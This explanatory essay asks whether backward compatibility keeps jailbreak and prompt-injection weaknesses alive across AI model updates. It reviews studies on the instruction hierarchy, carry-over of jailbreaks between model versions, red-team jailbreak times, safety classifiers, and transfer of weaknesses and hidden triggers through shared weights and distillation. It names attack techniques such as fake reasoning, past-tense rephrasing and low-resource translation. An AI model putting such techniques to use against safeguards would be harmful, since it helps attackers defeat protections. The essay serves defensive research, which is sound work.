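The main attempted fix is the *instruction hierarchy*, which Wallace and colleagues described in 2024. It trains a model to rank text by its source, so that a user can't override the developer and a web page can't override either.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives one version of the ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and then defaults that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some.

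Models now resist the simpler attacks fairly well. When Ye and colleagues hid plain instructions in a web page, most models followed them no more than 2% of the time. Adding fake reasoning to the same instructions raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. The researchers argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise familiar attacks rather than to keep track of who is speaking.

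OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the company found that its models had improved at respecting the ranking of instructions. These figures also cover personality and tone, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a determined attacker.

### From "system" to "developer" messages

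OpenAI's original format used the label "system" for the application developer's standing instructions. OpenAI introduced a "developer" label for these instructions with its o1 reasoning models, and its Model Spec reserves "system" for messages from OpenAI itself. Existing applications still sent the old "system" label.

According to a reply in *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the API converted "system" messages to "developer" messages for o1 and did the reverse for GPT-4o. The reply, which appears to come from OpenAI, describes the two labels as "both forwards and backwards compatible".

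The conversion did not cover every model. Another user in the same thread reported that the API had rejected a "system" message. According to a user in *Three flavors of System Messages is a bit too much*, the API accepted either label except on o1-preview and o1-mini, which supported neither. *Support for o1-preview & o1-mini* records that the Discourse forum software had this problem.

For the models it covered, the conversion kept old code running but limited the authority of that code's "system" messages. They still outranked the user's messages but now ranked below OpenAI's own.

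However, the API can convert only a message's label, and can't distinguish instructions from other text inside the message. Suppose the rail company copies notices from station websites into its system prompt. If an attacker plants an instruction in one of those notices, the conversion gives that instruction the developer's authority.

Documents pasted into a user's message raise the same problem. Under the 2025 Model Spec, plain text in that message can count as an instruction unless it is in quotation marks or labelled as untrusted. OpenAI defines a separate content type for untrusted text, though it warns that some of its definitions describe features still in development. An old application that pastes in documents without a label doesn't benefit from this type. OpenAI can't solve this by treating all unlabelled text as data, because its models would then ignore users' requests.

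### What companies tell developers about old prompts

Anthropic describes the move from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 as "mostly drop-in", but its checklist tells developers to review system prompts and other instructions written for earlier models. Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but Fable 5.2 still thinks despite such an instruction at medium effort and above. An application that relied on the instruction and allowed only a short response may therefore get no answer.

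Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make the results worse. It also says that Fable 5 has a safeguard against attempts to extract its internal reasoning, which may make it refuse when a prompt tells it to write out that reasoning in its answer. An honest developer might have written such a line so that a maths tutor would show its working. Anthropic advises developers to search their old prompts for these lines, so it evidently chose to add the safeguard even though some old prompts could trigger it.

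OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 keeps more of the old arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". The guidance on interpretation has changed, with a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But OpenAI doesn't want a model to replace a person's decision with its own guess about what that person would eventually want.

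An old system prompt therefore keeps its rank, but a new model may interpret it differently. The rail company's model might now help a passenger find a taxi, because the developer would probably approve. Developers may welcome this, although an application that relied on a literal reading could break.

Better judgment could also improve security, since considering what the user wants could help a model reject a web page's instruction to send away private files. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out people's intentions, but an attacker might plant misleading context. The Model Spec describes OpenAI's goals, and the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

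### Is compatibility the cause?

Backward compatibility is a weak explanation for why attacks that omit the markers still work on some models. Google and Anthropic already controlled the format when Jiang and colleagues ran their tests, so the need to support old applications had not stopped them from blocking these attacks.

The backward compatibility explanation fails for forged markers and imitated style because it doesn't meet the second condition of the four-part test, that a fix existed. Training makes the known attacks less effective, but no developer has shown that its model can reliably tell a real instruction from a good imitation. The weakness appears in models from six developers that use different templates, which suggests a general difficulty in separating instructions from data that a new company with no existing customers would face too.

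Compatibility could still delay a better format once someone finds one. Developers would have to go through their old prompts and separate the instructions from the data. A company would probably support both formats in the meantime, and attackers could keep using the old one. Such a delay is plausible, but no company has said that it held back a safer format for this reason.

A company's internal design records or release notes could settle the question. Compatibility would be the cause if they showed that a new format stopped forged instructions in tests, but the company delayed it because old prompts would break. If forged instructions still got through in tests where every prompt used the new format, the obstacle would be technical. A system card could provide similar evidence by reporting the same model's attack success rates with each format.

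## Whether old jailbreaks still work on later releases

Several research teams have run jailbreaks against successive releases of the same models. Some found newer models harder to break, and others found no steady improvement. They disagree partly because saying an old jailbreak "still works" can mean three different things.

### Same text, same technique or any attack

A researcher might send the new model the exact text that worked on the old one. Another might keep the technique, such as spreading a harmful request over several messages, but reword it until it suits the new model. A third might ignore old attacks and ask only whether anyone can jailbreak the new model at all.

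Suppose a team writes 400 attack texts for an old model and 200 of them succeed. The developer releases a replacement, and 60 of those 200 also succeed on it, a carry-over rate of 30%. The team then writes 400 new texts for the replacement with the same effort, and 200 succeed. Most of the old texts that worked have stopped working, but an attacker who is willing to write new texts succeeds as often as before.

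The 30% also needs a baseline. A model's output is partly random, so if the team sent the 200 successful texts to the old model again, perhaps only 170 would succeed. Some of the apparent improvement would then be due to chance.

A model can resist some known jailbreaks but not others. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that four existing attacks never succeeded in a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers' own method still worked, at a reduced rate, after they had disclosed it.

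The most relevant evidence for the compatibility explanation is whether old techniques still work when reworded. If a developer keeps an old request format for existing customers, attacks that depend on that format should still work after some adjustment, while other attacks may stop working. None of the studies below separated attacks that depend on an old format from those that don't. The fact that a model can be jailbroken at all is weak evidence about compatibility, since a new company's first model could be jailbroken too.

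### Attacks that adapt to each version

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated jailbreak methods on versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. Each method repeatedly rewrites its attack based on the target model's answers, so the study measured whether the techniques still work on later versions rather than whether specific old prompts do. The researchers ran each test three times on a set of forbidden questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

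| Models | Result under attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The November 2023 version resisted better than those of June 2023 and January 2024 |
| GPT-4 | The January 2024 version resisted all three methods best, and the April 2024 version was the weakest against one of them |
| GPT-4o | The newest version, from November 2024, resisted best |
| Llama, smallest size | Llama 3 resisted two methods better than Llama 2, and one worse |
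| Qwen, smallest size | Newer versions resisted better |
| Qwen, middle size | The newest version did worse than earlier ones |
| Qwen, largest size | Newer versions were no safer |

The Llama row compares only the versions tuned for chat. Liu and colleagues also tested base models, which developers release before most of the safety training. The Llama 3 base model did badly, but that is weak evidence of how customers fared when they moved from one chat model to the next.

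The newest version of the middle-sized Qwen refused more forbidden questions than its predecessors when the researchers asked them directly, but automated attacks succeeded against it more often. A developer who tested only direct questions would have seen an improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to attacks.

### Attacks written once and reused

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found, more encouragingly, that jailbreak success rates fell in newer models, most clearly within a single family. They applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models.

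To save money and treat the targets equally, the researchers didn't tailor the attacks to each one, so the experiment mostly measured whether fixed texts still work. Where a method needed a model to write or refine the text, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini. One method reuses hand-written prompts that Shen and colleagues collected for a 2024 study, of the kind people shared online in the early days of jailbreaking.

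Both studies could be right. Jailbreak texts refined on an older model tend to fit that model, so they would work less well on later releases even if nobody had made those releases safer. Attacks that adapt to the newer model make up for this. But poor fit probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because several of the 11 methods use a general trick, such as rephrasing a request in the past tense, that has little to do with any particular model.

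The choice of models also affects the results. Liu and colleagues compared some OpenAI versions released only months apart, which makes it easy to spot a release that is more vulnerable than the one before it. A trend across a dozen models can hide such regressions.

The studies agree that more capable models are not necessarily safer. Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models sometimes looked safer because they couldn't follow a complicated attack and produced something useless. Liu and colleagues found that larger Llama models often resisted attacks less well than smaller ones. A new model that follows instructions better may therefore be vulnerable to attacks that were too complicated for the old one, which could cancel out some of its safety training.

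### What counts as a success

Researchers also disagree about when a jailbreak has worked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging the answers. One attack translated the requests into languages that models handle poorly. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

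Whether an old jailbreak still works also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also gave Llama 2 the 50 requests with no jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when they made each request once, but when they made each one 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. Some of those may be false alarms, because the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

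Huang and colleagues tested the judges on 330 answers that people had already labelled. None of the answers contained a standard refusal phrase, but the paper's published rates imply that only 73 were successful jailbreaks. The judge from one earlier benchmark identified 72 of the 73, but it matched only 29% of all the labels because it counted so many useless answers as harmful. A second judge identified about a quarter of the 73, and none after the researchers switched its underlying model to the more capable GPT-5.1.

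Changing the judge that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded could mislead anyone who compares model generations. A team that tests an old model one year and its replacement the next may upgrade its judge in between. If the new judge counts fewer responses as successful jailbreaks, the measured success rate will fall even if the two models are equally vulnerable.

### Safety scores without attacks

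*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three generations each of the open model families Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It used no jailbreaks. From one generation to the next, scores changed by 8.0 points on average, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Scores fell in 19 of 40 cases.

Two of the tests concerned safety, one on recognising toxic text and one on when to refuse. Scores on these fell in 7 of 16 cases. Yi improved every time and Qwen got worse every time, so a study of either family alone would have found a clear trend.

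These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because a model that can identify requests it should refuse may still comply when attacked. All the models tested were also small. Still, the results show that a company can't assume an old model's safety scores apply to its replacement.

### How long experts need to break in

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced systems since 2023. Its red team, which plays the attacker, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the team found one for every system it tested.

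Some systems have become harder to jailbreak. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two systems released six months apart. It broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. Measured by time, that is about 40 times as much expert effort.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a change "between model generations", but the institute itself refers to them only as "two leading systems". They may have come from different developers, in which case the comparison doesn't show one company fixing its own old weakness. Expert time is also a rough measure, as Davies (2025) acknowledges in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies, who leads the red team, adds that the team's methods improve whenever defences do. If so, the seven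 hours may understate how much stronger the later system was.

Protection varies just as much within a single model. Davies describes one that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, jailbreaking time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In a public competition, models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The institute attributes the gains mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

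This unevenness counts against two simple explanations of why weaknesses survive. If nobody knew how to make jailbreaks harder, models would be no better protected against biological misuse than against anything else. If companies kept the weaknesses mainly to support old applications, it would be odd for protection to vary so much within a single model that has a single set of customers. The cost of safeguards and their effect on the model's usefulness explain the pattern better. The institute notes that a topic with few harmless uses may be easier to block without hindering honest users.

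Later tests had similar results. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in May the institute's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That is close to the earlier seven hours, but the two tests involved different kinds of misuse, so the similar times don't show that progress had stopped.

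In July, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and that neither had a universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break. Costs differed more than a hundredfold among models on sale at the same time, so a customer's choice of company may matter more than whether the model is the newest.

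### Repairing known jailbreaks at Anthropic

Developers can repair a jailbreak between releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company does this for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic runs its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people took part in an average month.

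Anthropic had predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In February, it reported that it had not learned of any since introducing stronger classifiers in May 2025, so it could not measure how quickly it fixed public jailbreaks. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks that outsiders reported privately, but these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped".

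In the same report, Anthropic says that many well-known universal jailbreaks still get past the refusals of most current models that lack such classifiers, citing research from 2023 and 2024 as examples. If so, many companies' models have stayed vulnerable to the same techniques for two years or more, and the best-protected services mostly block the attacks with classifiers while the underlying models remain vulnerable.

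Anthropic lists four factors that affect how and when it responds to a jailbreak: whether the method is public, how well it works, what the repair would cost, and its "impact on legitimate user experience". The last comes close to the fourth condition of the compatibility test, since Anthropic may choose a slower or narrower repair to spare legitimate users. But in the report, Anthropic doesn't say that it delayed any particular repair for this reason. The concern also isn't limited to existing customers, since a classifier that blocks harmless biology questions annoys new ones just as much.

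Anthropic's exemptions have the same limitation. Anthropic lets some vetted customers, including up to 10,000 people at one life-sciences company, use its models without these classifiers because their legitimate work requires it. This narrows a protection for the sake of honest use, but it isn't grandfathering, because customers qualify through need and vetting rather than by having old code.

A company's account of its own defences can also be incomplete. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors talk to its models in its February report. Like Google's compatibility endpoint, these platforms were a second route to the models that lacked a protection the main route had.

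### Changes that outside tests can miss

Developers increasingly rely on layers of defence, and CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a harmful request may now have to get past several systems instead of one. An outside tester usually sees only whether the request got through. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in one comparison. Someone who tested the service before and after this change might conclude that Anthropic had trained a safer model, although the whole difference came from the classifiers.

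Even if testers pin a model snapshot, the same jailbreak could fail in March and work in June, because the company can change the classifiers around the model. Anthropic has changed its own repeatedly, sometimes to strengthen them and sometimes to make them cheaper to run.

A model's general name can also start pointing to a different snapshot, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 models. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 weekly from January 2024, and results on several tasks shifted abruptly around one such switch on 16 February. They tracked only classification tasks because running every jailbreak each week would have taken too long, so it is not known whether jailbreak resistance also shifted then.

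Once a company retires a snapshot, outsiders can't test it with a newer attack or a better judge. They can only rely on the answers earlier researchers saved, which may be incomplete. Fan and colleagues, for example, kept only totals, so their records don't show which individual answers changed.

The questions also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues used an existing collection of forbidden questions, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 of their own, and Nguyen and colleagues took 50 from AdvBench. Reusing a public set makes studies easier to compare, but a developer may have trained a newer model on it, deliberately or not. The model might then refuse those questions without being safer in general.

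### What safety training can cost

None of these studies recorded why a weakness remained, but Liu and colleagues did run a small experiment on what a fix might break. They trained a copy of a Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples and compared it with the original. The copy resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three of five classification tasks. This is direct evidence for the compatibility test's third condition, that a fix can damage legitimate uses, though it comes from one small model. Mixing ordinary examples into the safety training might avoid some of the damage.

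Something similar may have happened with GPT-3.5. Of the three versions tested, the one from November 2023 was the best at resisting jailbreaks and the worst at classification. It scored 18.9% on one test of labeling reviews as positive or negative, far below chance, because it often ignored the required answer format. The other two scored 87.4% and 74.2%. The next release, in January 2024, was better at classifying text but worse at resisting jailbreaks.

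If compatibility were keeping weaknesses alive, one would expect a company to tighten a model's safety, find that this broke customers' applications, and then loosen it again. OpenAI did not give that explanation. Liu and colleagues only suggest that new safety systems may have caused the poor classification, and they could not check. Even if they are right, a company with no existing customers would also have wanted to repair a model that couldn't reliably sort reviews.

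## Experiments on what new models inherit

Researchers who train their own models know whether they trained a new one from scratch or built it on an old one, which outsiders testing a company's models seldom know. These researchers also have no customers who need the new model to be compatible with the old one, so if weaknesses pass from one model to the next, something other than compatibility must be responsible.

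### Repeating the pretraining

Chang and colleagues modeled their October 2026 experiment on twin studies. They started with DataDecide, a public collection of small language models that covers 25 data recipes, each a different selection of pretraining text, with three separately pretrained models per recipe. They safety-trained two copies of each of these 75 models on the same examples, changing only the order, which produced 150 models. They then ran each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

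For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between these failure rates across the prompts, after correcting for the randomness of the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models had the same pattern of vulnerability, while 0 would mean that a jailbreak's success on one model would not help predict its success on the other.

| What the two models shared | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carried over | Best template stayed best |
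|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A jailbreak counted as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. The last column covers 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings that can hold different harmful requests.

For all 25 recipes, a new pretraining run changed the pattern far more than new data did. To find out why, the researchers pretrained one of the models twice more with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The only remaining differences were tiny ones in how the hardware and software did the arithmetic, yet the three models' patterns correlated with one another at just 0.844. The pattern seems to belong to one set of trained weights, and even the same developer can't reproduce it by following the same recipe.

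The absolute failure rates are less trustworthy. The automated judge missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8%, while a check against human labels put it at about 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did.

### What a reused base passes on

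These results are strong evidence that weaknesses can carry over to a new model through the weights alone. A developer who keeps the old base model and repeats the safety training should expect the old jailbreaks to work in nearly the same pattern, even if no customer needs the old behaviour.

A real update would probably preserve less of the pattern than 0.984 suggests, because the developer would also change the safety training. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and again found that a shared pretraining run made models much more alike. But both models in each comparison were trained on the same safety data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the pattern would survive if a developer kept the base model and replaced the safety data.

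Starting again with a new base model also helps less than the 27% figure might suggest. The tenth of the prompts that worked best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. An attacker whose favourite template no longer worked best would therefore still have plenty of others.

Models that shared neither a pretraining run nor a data recipe still had 58.7% of their reliable jailbreaks in common. Inheritance can't explain that overlap. Some of it may come from the safety training, which was the same for all 150 models, and some from jailbreaks that work on almost any model because nobody knows how to train models to resist them.

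New data can still make a model safer overall. The data recipe accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed, but had little effect on which prompts made them fail.

The largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The researchers needed several complete pretraining runs of the same recipe, and a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model can take about 15,000 hours on one high-end chip. They found the same effect at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range from which to predict the behaviour of much larger models. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from models that other developers have adapted. In *One Leak Away*, they found that jailbreaks developed on a publicly released model worked better on versions fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated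 models did.

### Similar models and imitation

Models can also share weaknesses without sharing weights. Before a model answers, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

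The researchers used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten answers to each attack from every model. To measure how similar two models were, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, then calculated how much the two models' lists overlapped.

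Whenever two models had very similar representations, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. Some pairs with dissimilar representations also shared many jailbreaks. The link between similarity and shared jailbreaks was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to weaken as models get larger.

Angell and colleagues then used distillation to make models more similar. In three experiments, they trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" from a different family. The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful one. To preserve the student's safety training, they also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the largest pair, and by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two. In all three experiments, jailbreaks that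 worked well on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

In an update, the old model would be the teacher and the new one the student, so the relevant question is whether the teacher's jailbreaks work on the student. Transfer from student to teacher can rise even if no more of the teacher's jailbreaks work on the student. Suppose 80 jailbreaks work on the student and 40 of them also work on the teacher, a transfer rate of 50%. If imitating the teacher makes the student resist 20 of the other 40, the rate rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%, although the student has no new weaknesses. Angell and colleagues' conclusion that the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities is plausible, but the transfer rates alone don't prove it.

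An older study of image classifiers, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022), did test the direction that matters for updates, from the existing model to the new one. It altered images to fool a teacher model and then tested them on student models. The images fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time, and students trained to imitate the teacher 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar experiment, images designed to fool an unrelated network worked about equally well on both kinds of student, so imitation had passed on something specific to the teacher. The effect was fairly small, and it disappeared when the teacher's architecture was very different from the student's.

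Training one model to imitate another may also add little similarity when the two are already alike. When Angell and colleagues distilled one Llama model into another, the models' similarity barely changed. This result is relevant to updates because many of them replace a model with another from the same family.

In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared the answers of 82 models from 24 providers. For most types of question, they predicted a model's attack success rate more accurately from the rates of models that gave similar answers than from its provider's average. Even comparing answers to harmless questions worked fairly well. A replacement that behaves much like its predecessor may therefore be about as easy to jailbreak, though the study didn't test whether the same attacks would work on both.

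### How compatibility can enter training

Developers can explicitly train a new model to resemble the old one. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at Apple for models that specialise in one task, such as summarising conversations. Each model combines a general base model with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained for the task. The method has five steps.

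1. The developer starts with an old base model and its adapter.
2. When a new base model arrives, the developer trains a new adapter for it on the same task. This is the ordinary update.
3. The developer makes a copy of the new adapter and trains it further on the same examples, one token at a time.
4. If the model with the copied adapter predicts the right token, training pulls its probabilities towards those of the ordinary update. If it predicts a wrong token, training pulls them towards those of the old model.
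5. The developer releases the new base model with the copied adapter, and no longer needs the old model.

The quantity that training tries to minimise is

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*ᵢ · KL(old ‖ current) + (1 − *m*ᵢ) · KL(new ‖ current)],

where *n* is the number of tokens and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The switch *m*ᵢ is 1 if the current prediction for token *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right.

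MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally good. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, it cut the negative flip rate by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. But it also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to flip. If flips had fallen in proportion to errors, the rate would have been about 7.8%. More than half of the reduction may therefore come from better accuracy rather than closer resemblance to the old model.

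The method helped much less when an update brought large improvements. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, it reduced flips on a test of everyday physical reasoning by less than 1%. On school maths problems, it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points, probably because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of them and was a poor model to imitate.

Echterhoff and colleagues also consider it an advantage when the new model repeats the old one's mistakes where it can't do better, since users may have learned to work around them. That makes sense for a wrong summary, but when the mistake is complying with a jailbreak, repeating it helps attackers. The researchers warn that their method might transfer the old model's biases, and say they did not investigate this.

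Other compatibility methods use imitation too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lists distillation and combining several models as the usual ways to reduce negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the previous model to keep an image classifier's answers stable while the classifier learns new categories.

### Robustness lost during updates

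A compatibility method can protect customers' applications and still weaken security. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven image classifiers that their developers had trained to resist deliberately altered images. Even when the new model was more resistant overall, attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of the test images where they had failed against the old one.

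The next experiment tested an existing compatibility method, positive-congruent training, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. On average over ten updates, it reduced negative flips by 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate of attacks by 15.1 points. In the worst case, ordinary errors fell from 12.9% to 5.4% while the success rate of attacks rose from 40.7% to 84.1%, so a developer who checked only accuracy and negative flips would have seen an improvement.

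Angioni and colleagues' own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, trains the model on altered images and rewards it for classifying them correctly and for staying close to the improved new model. It also keeps the model close to the old one, but only on altered images that the old model classified correctly. On average, this reduced negative flips by 1.0 point, and attacks succeeded only 0.3 points more often than after an ordinary update. MUSCLE, by contrast, uses the old model as its reference wherever the new one is wrong, even if the old one was wrong too.

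The published results imply that about 81% of the images on which attacks had fooled the old model were still vulnerable after an ordinary update. The share was 91% with positive-congruent training and 82% with the robustness-congruent method.

Positive-congruent training also made the new model vulnerable on many images where the old model had resisted attack, so it weakened the new model in general. The 91% is therefore probably not mainly inherited through imitation. The training used only unaltered images, and further training on those may be enough to reduce a classifier's resistance, whatever model it imitates.

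### From imitation to inherited jailbreaks

Some compatibility methods train a new model to imitate its predecessor. Imitation can increase the number of attacks that work on both models, so these methods may preserve jailbreaks that an ordinary update would have removed. No published study appears to have tested this on language models.

One reason for doubt is that MUSCLE trains on ordinary examples of a task, which contain no jailbreaks. But a related experiment shows that hidden behaviour can sometimes pass through such data. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing certain trigger words, then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary requests. Students that learned from the teachers' written answers refused 1.1% of requests containing the trigger, while students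 that learned to match the teachers' probabilities for every token, as MUSCLE does, refused 57.5%. These figures are for the most successful of four triggers, which used common words from the training data. A typical jailbreak may leave fewer traces in ordinary text.

How much one model inherits from another may also depend on how closely they are related. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, then trained students on number sequences the teachers generated. When student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% did, with a typical increase of less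 than one point.

An update that keeps its predecessor's base model could thus pick up the old model's behaviors especially well. But Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such an update would share most of the old jailbreaks even without imitating the old model, so imitation would add few more.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare two updates built from the same new base model, with the same data and amount of training. One would be an ordinary update, and the other would add a compatibility objective, such as MUSCLE's, that pulls it towards the old model. Researchers would first confirm that the objective reduced negative flips, then try jailbreaks known to work on the old model against both updates.

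The experiments would need a third update that imitated an unrelated model, because imitation can weaken safety without passing on any particular flaw. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on the responses that OpenAI's o1-mini, which was safer than any of them, gave to jailbreaks. One model's jailbreak rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, although o1-mini's own rate was 3.1%.

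The ordinary update would also show how much of any effect came from the shared training data. That matters because Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited or Learned?* that students often learned a hidden trigger from the data alone, without a teacher.

The researchers should also test jailbreaks that failed on the old model. Suppose the jailbreaks that worked on the old model succeed 60% of the time on the ordinary update, 70% on the compatible one and 61% on the one that imitated an unrelated model. If the jailbreaks that failed on the old model have the same low success rate on all three updates, the compatible update has probably inherited the old model's weaknesses. If they also succeed more often on the compatible update, the extra training may have made it less safe in general.

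The experiment would need more than one model of each kind. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using a single model from each, they got the order of average vulnerability wrong 23.4% of the time. Starting with their models would take less work, since they have published the weights and the results for each prompt. One model could serve as the old version and another, from a separate pretraining run, as the new base, so that imitation could still increase the overlap. The experiment would then have to be repeated on larger open models.

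A positive result would not show that any AI company trains its models this way. It would also not fit the compatibility explanation as the four-part test defines it, because nobody would have withheld a fix. Some weaknesses would have persisted as a side effect of the developer training for stable answers.

Researchers could also test an update that uses Angioni and colleagues' idea and imitates the old model only where it responded well, including where it refused jailbreaks. If this update had equally few negative flips and allowed no extra jailbreaks, developers could keep customers' applications working without copying the old model's weaknesses.
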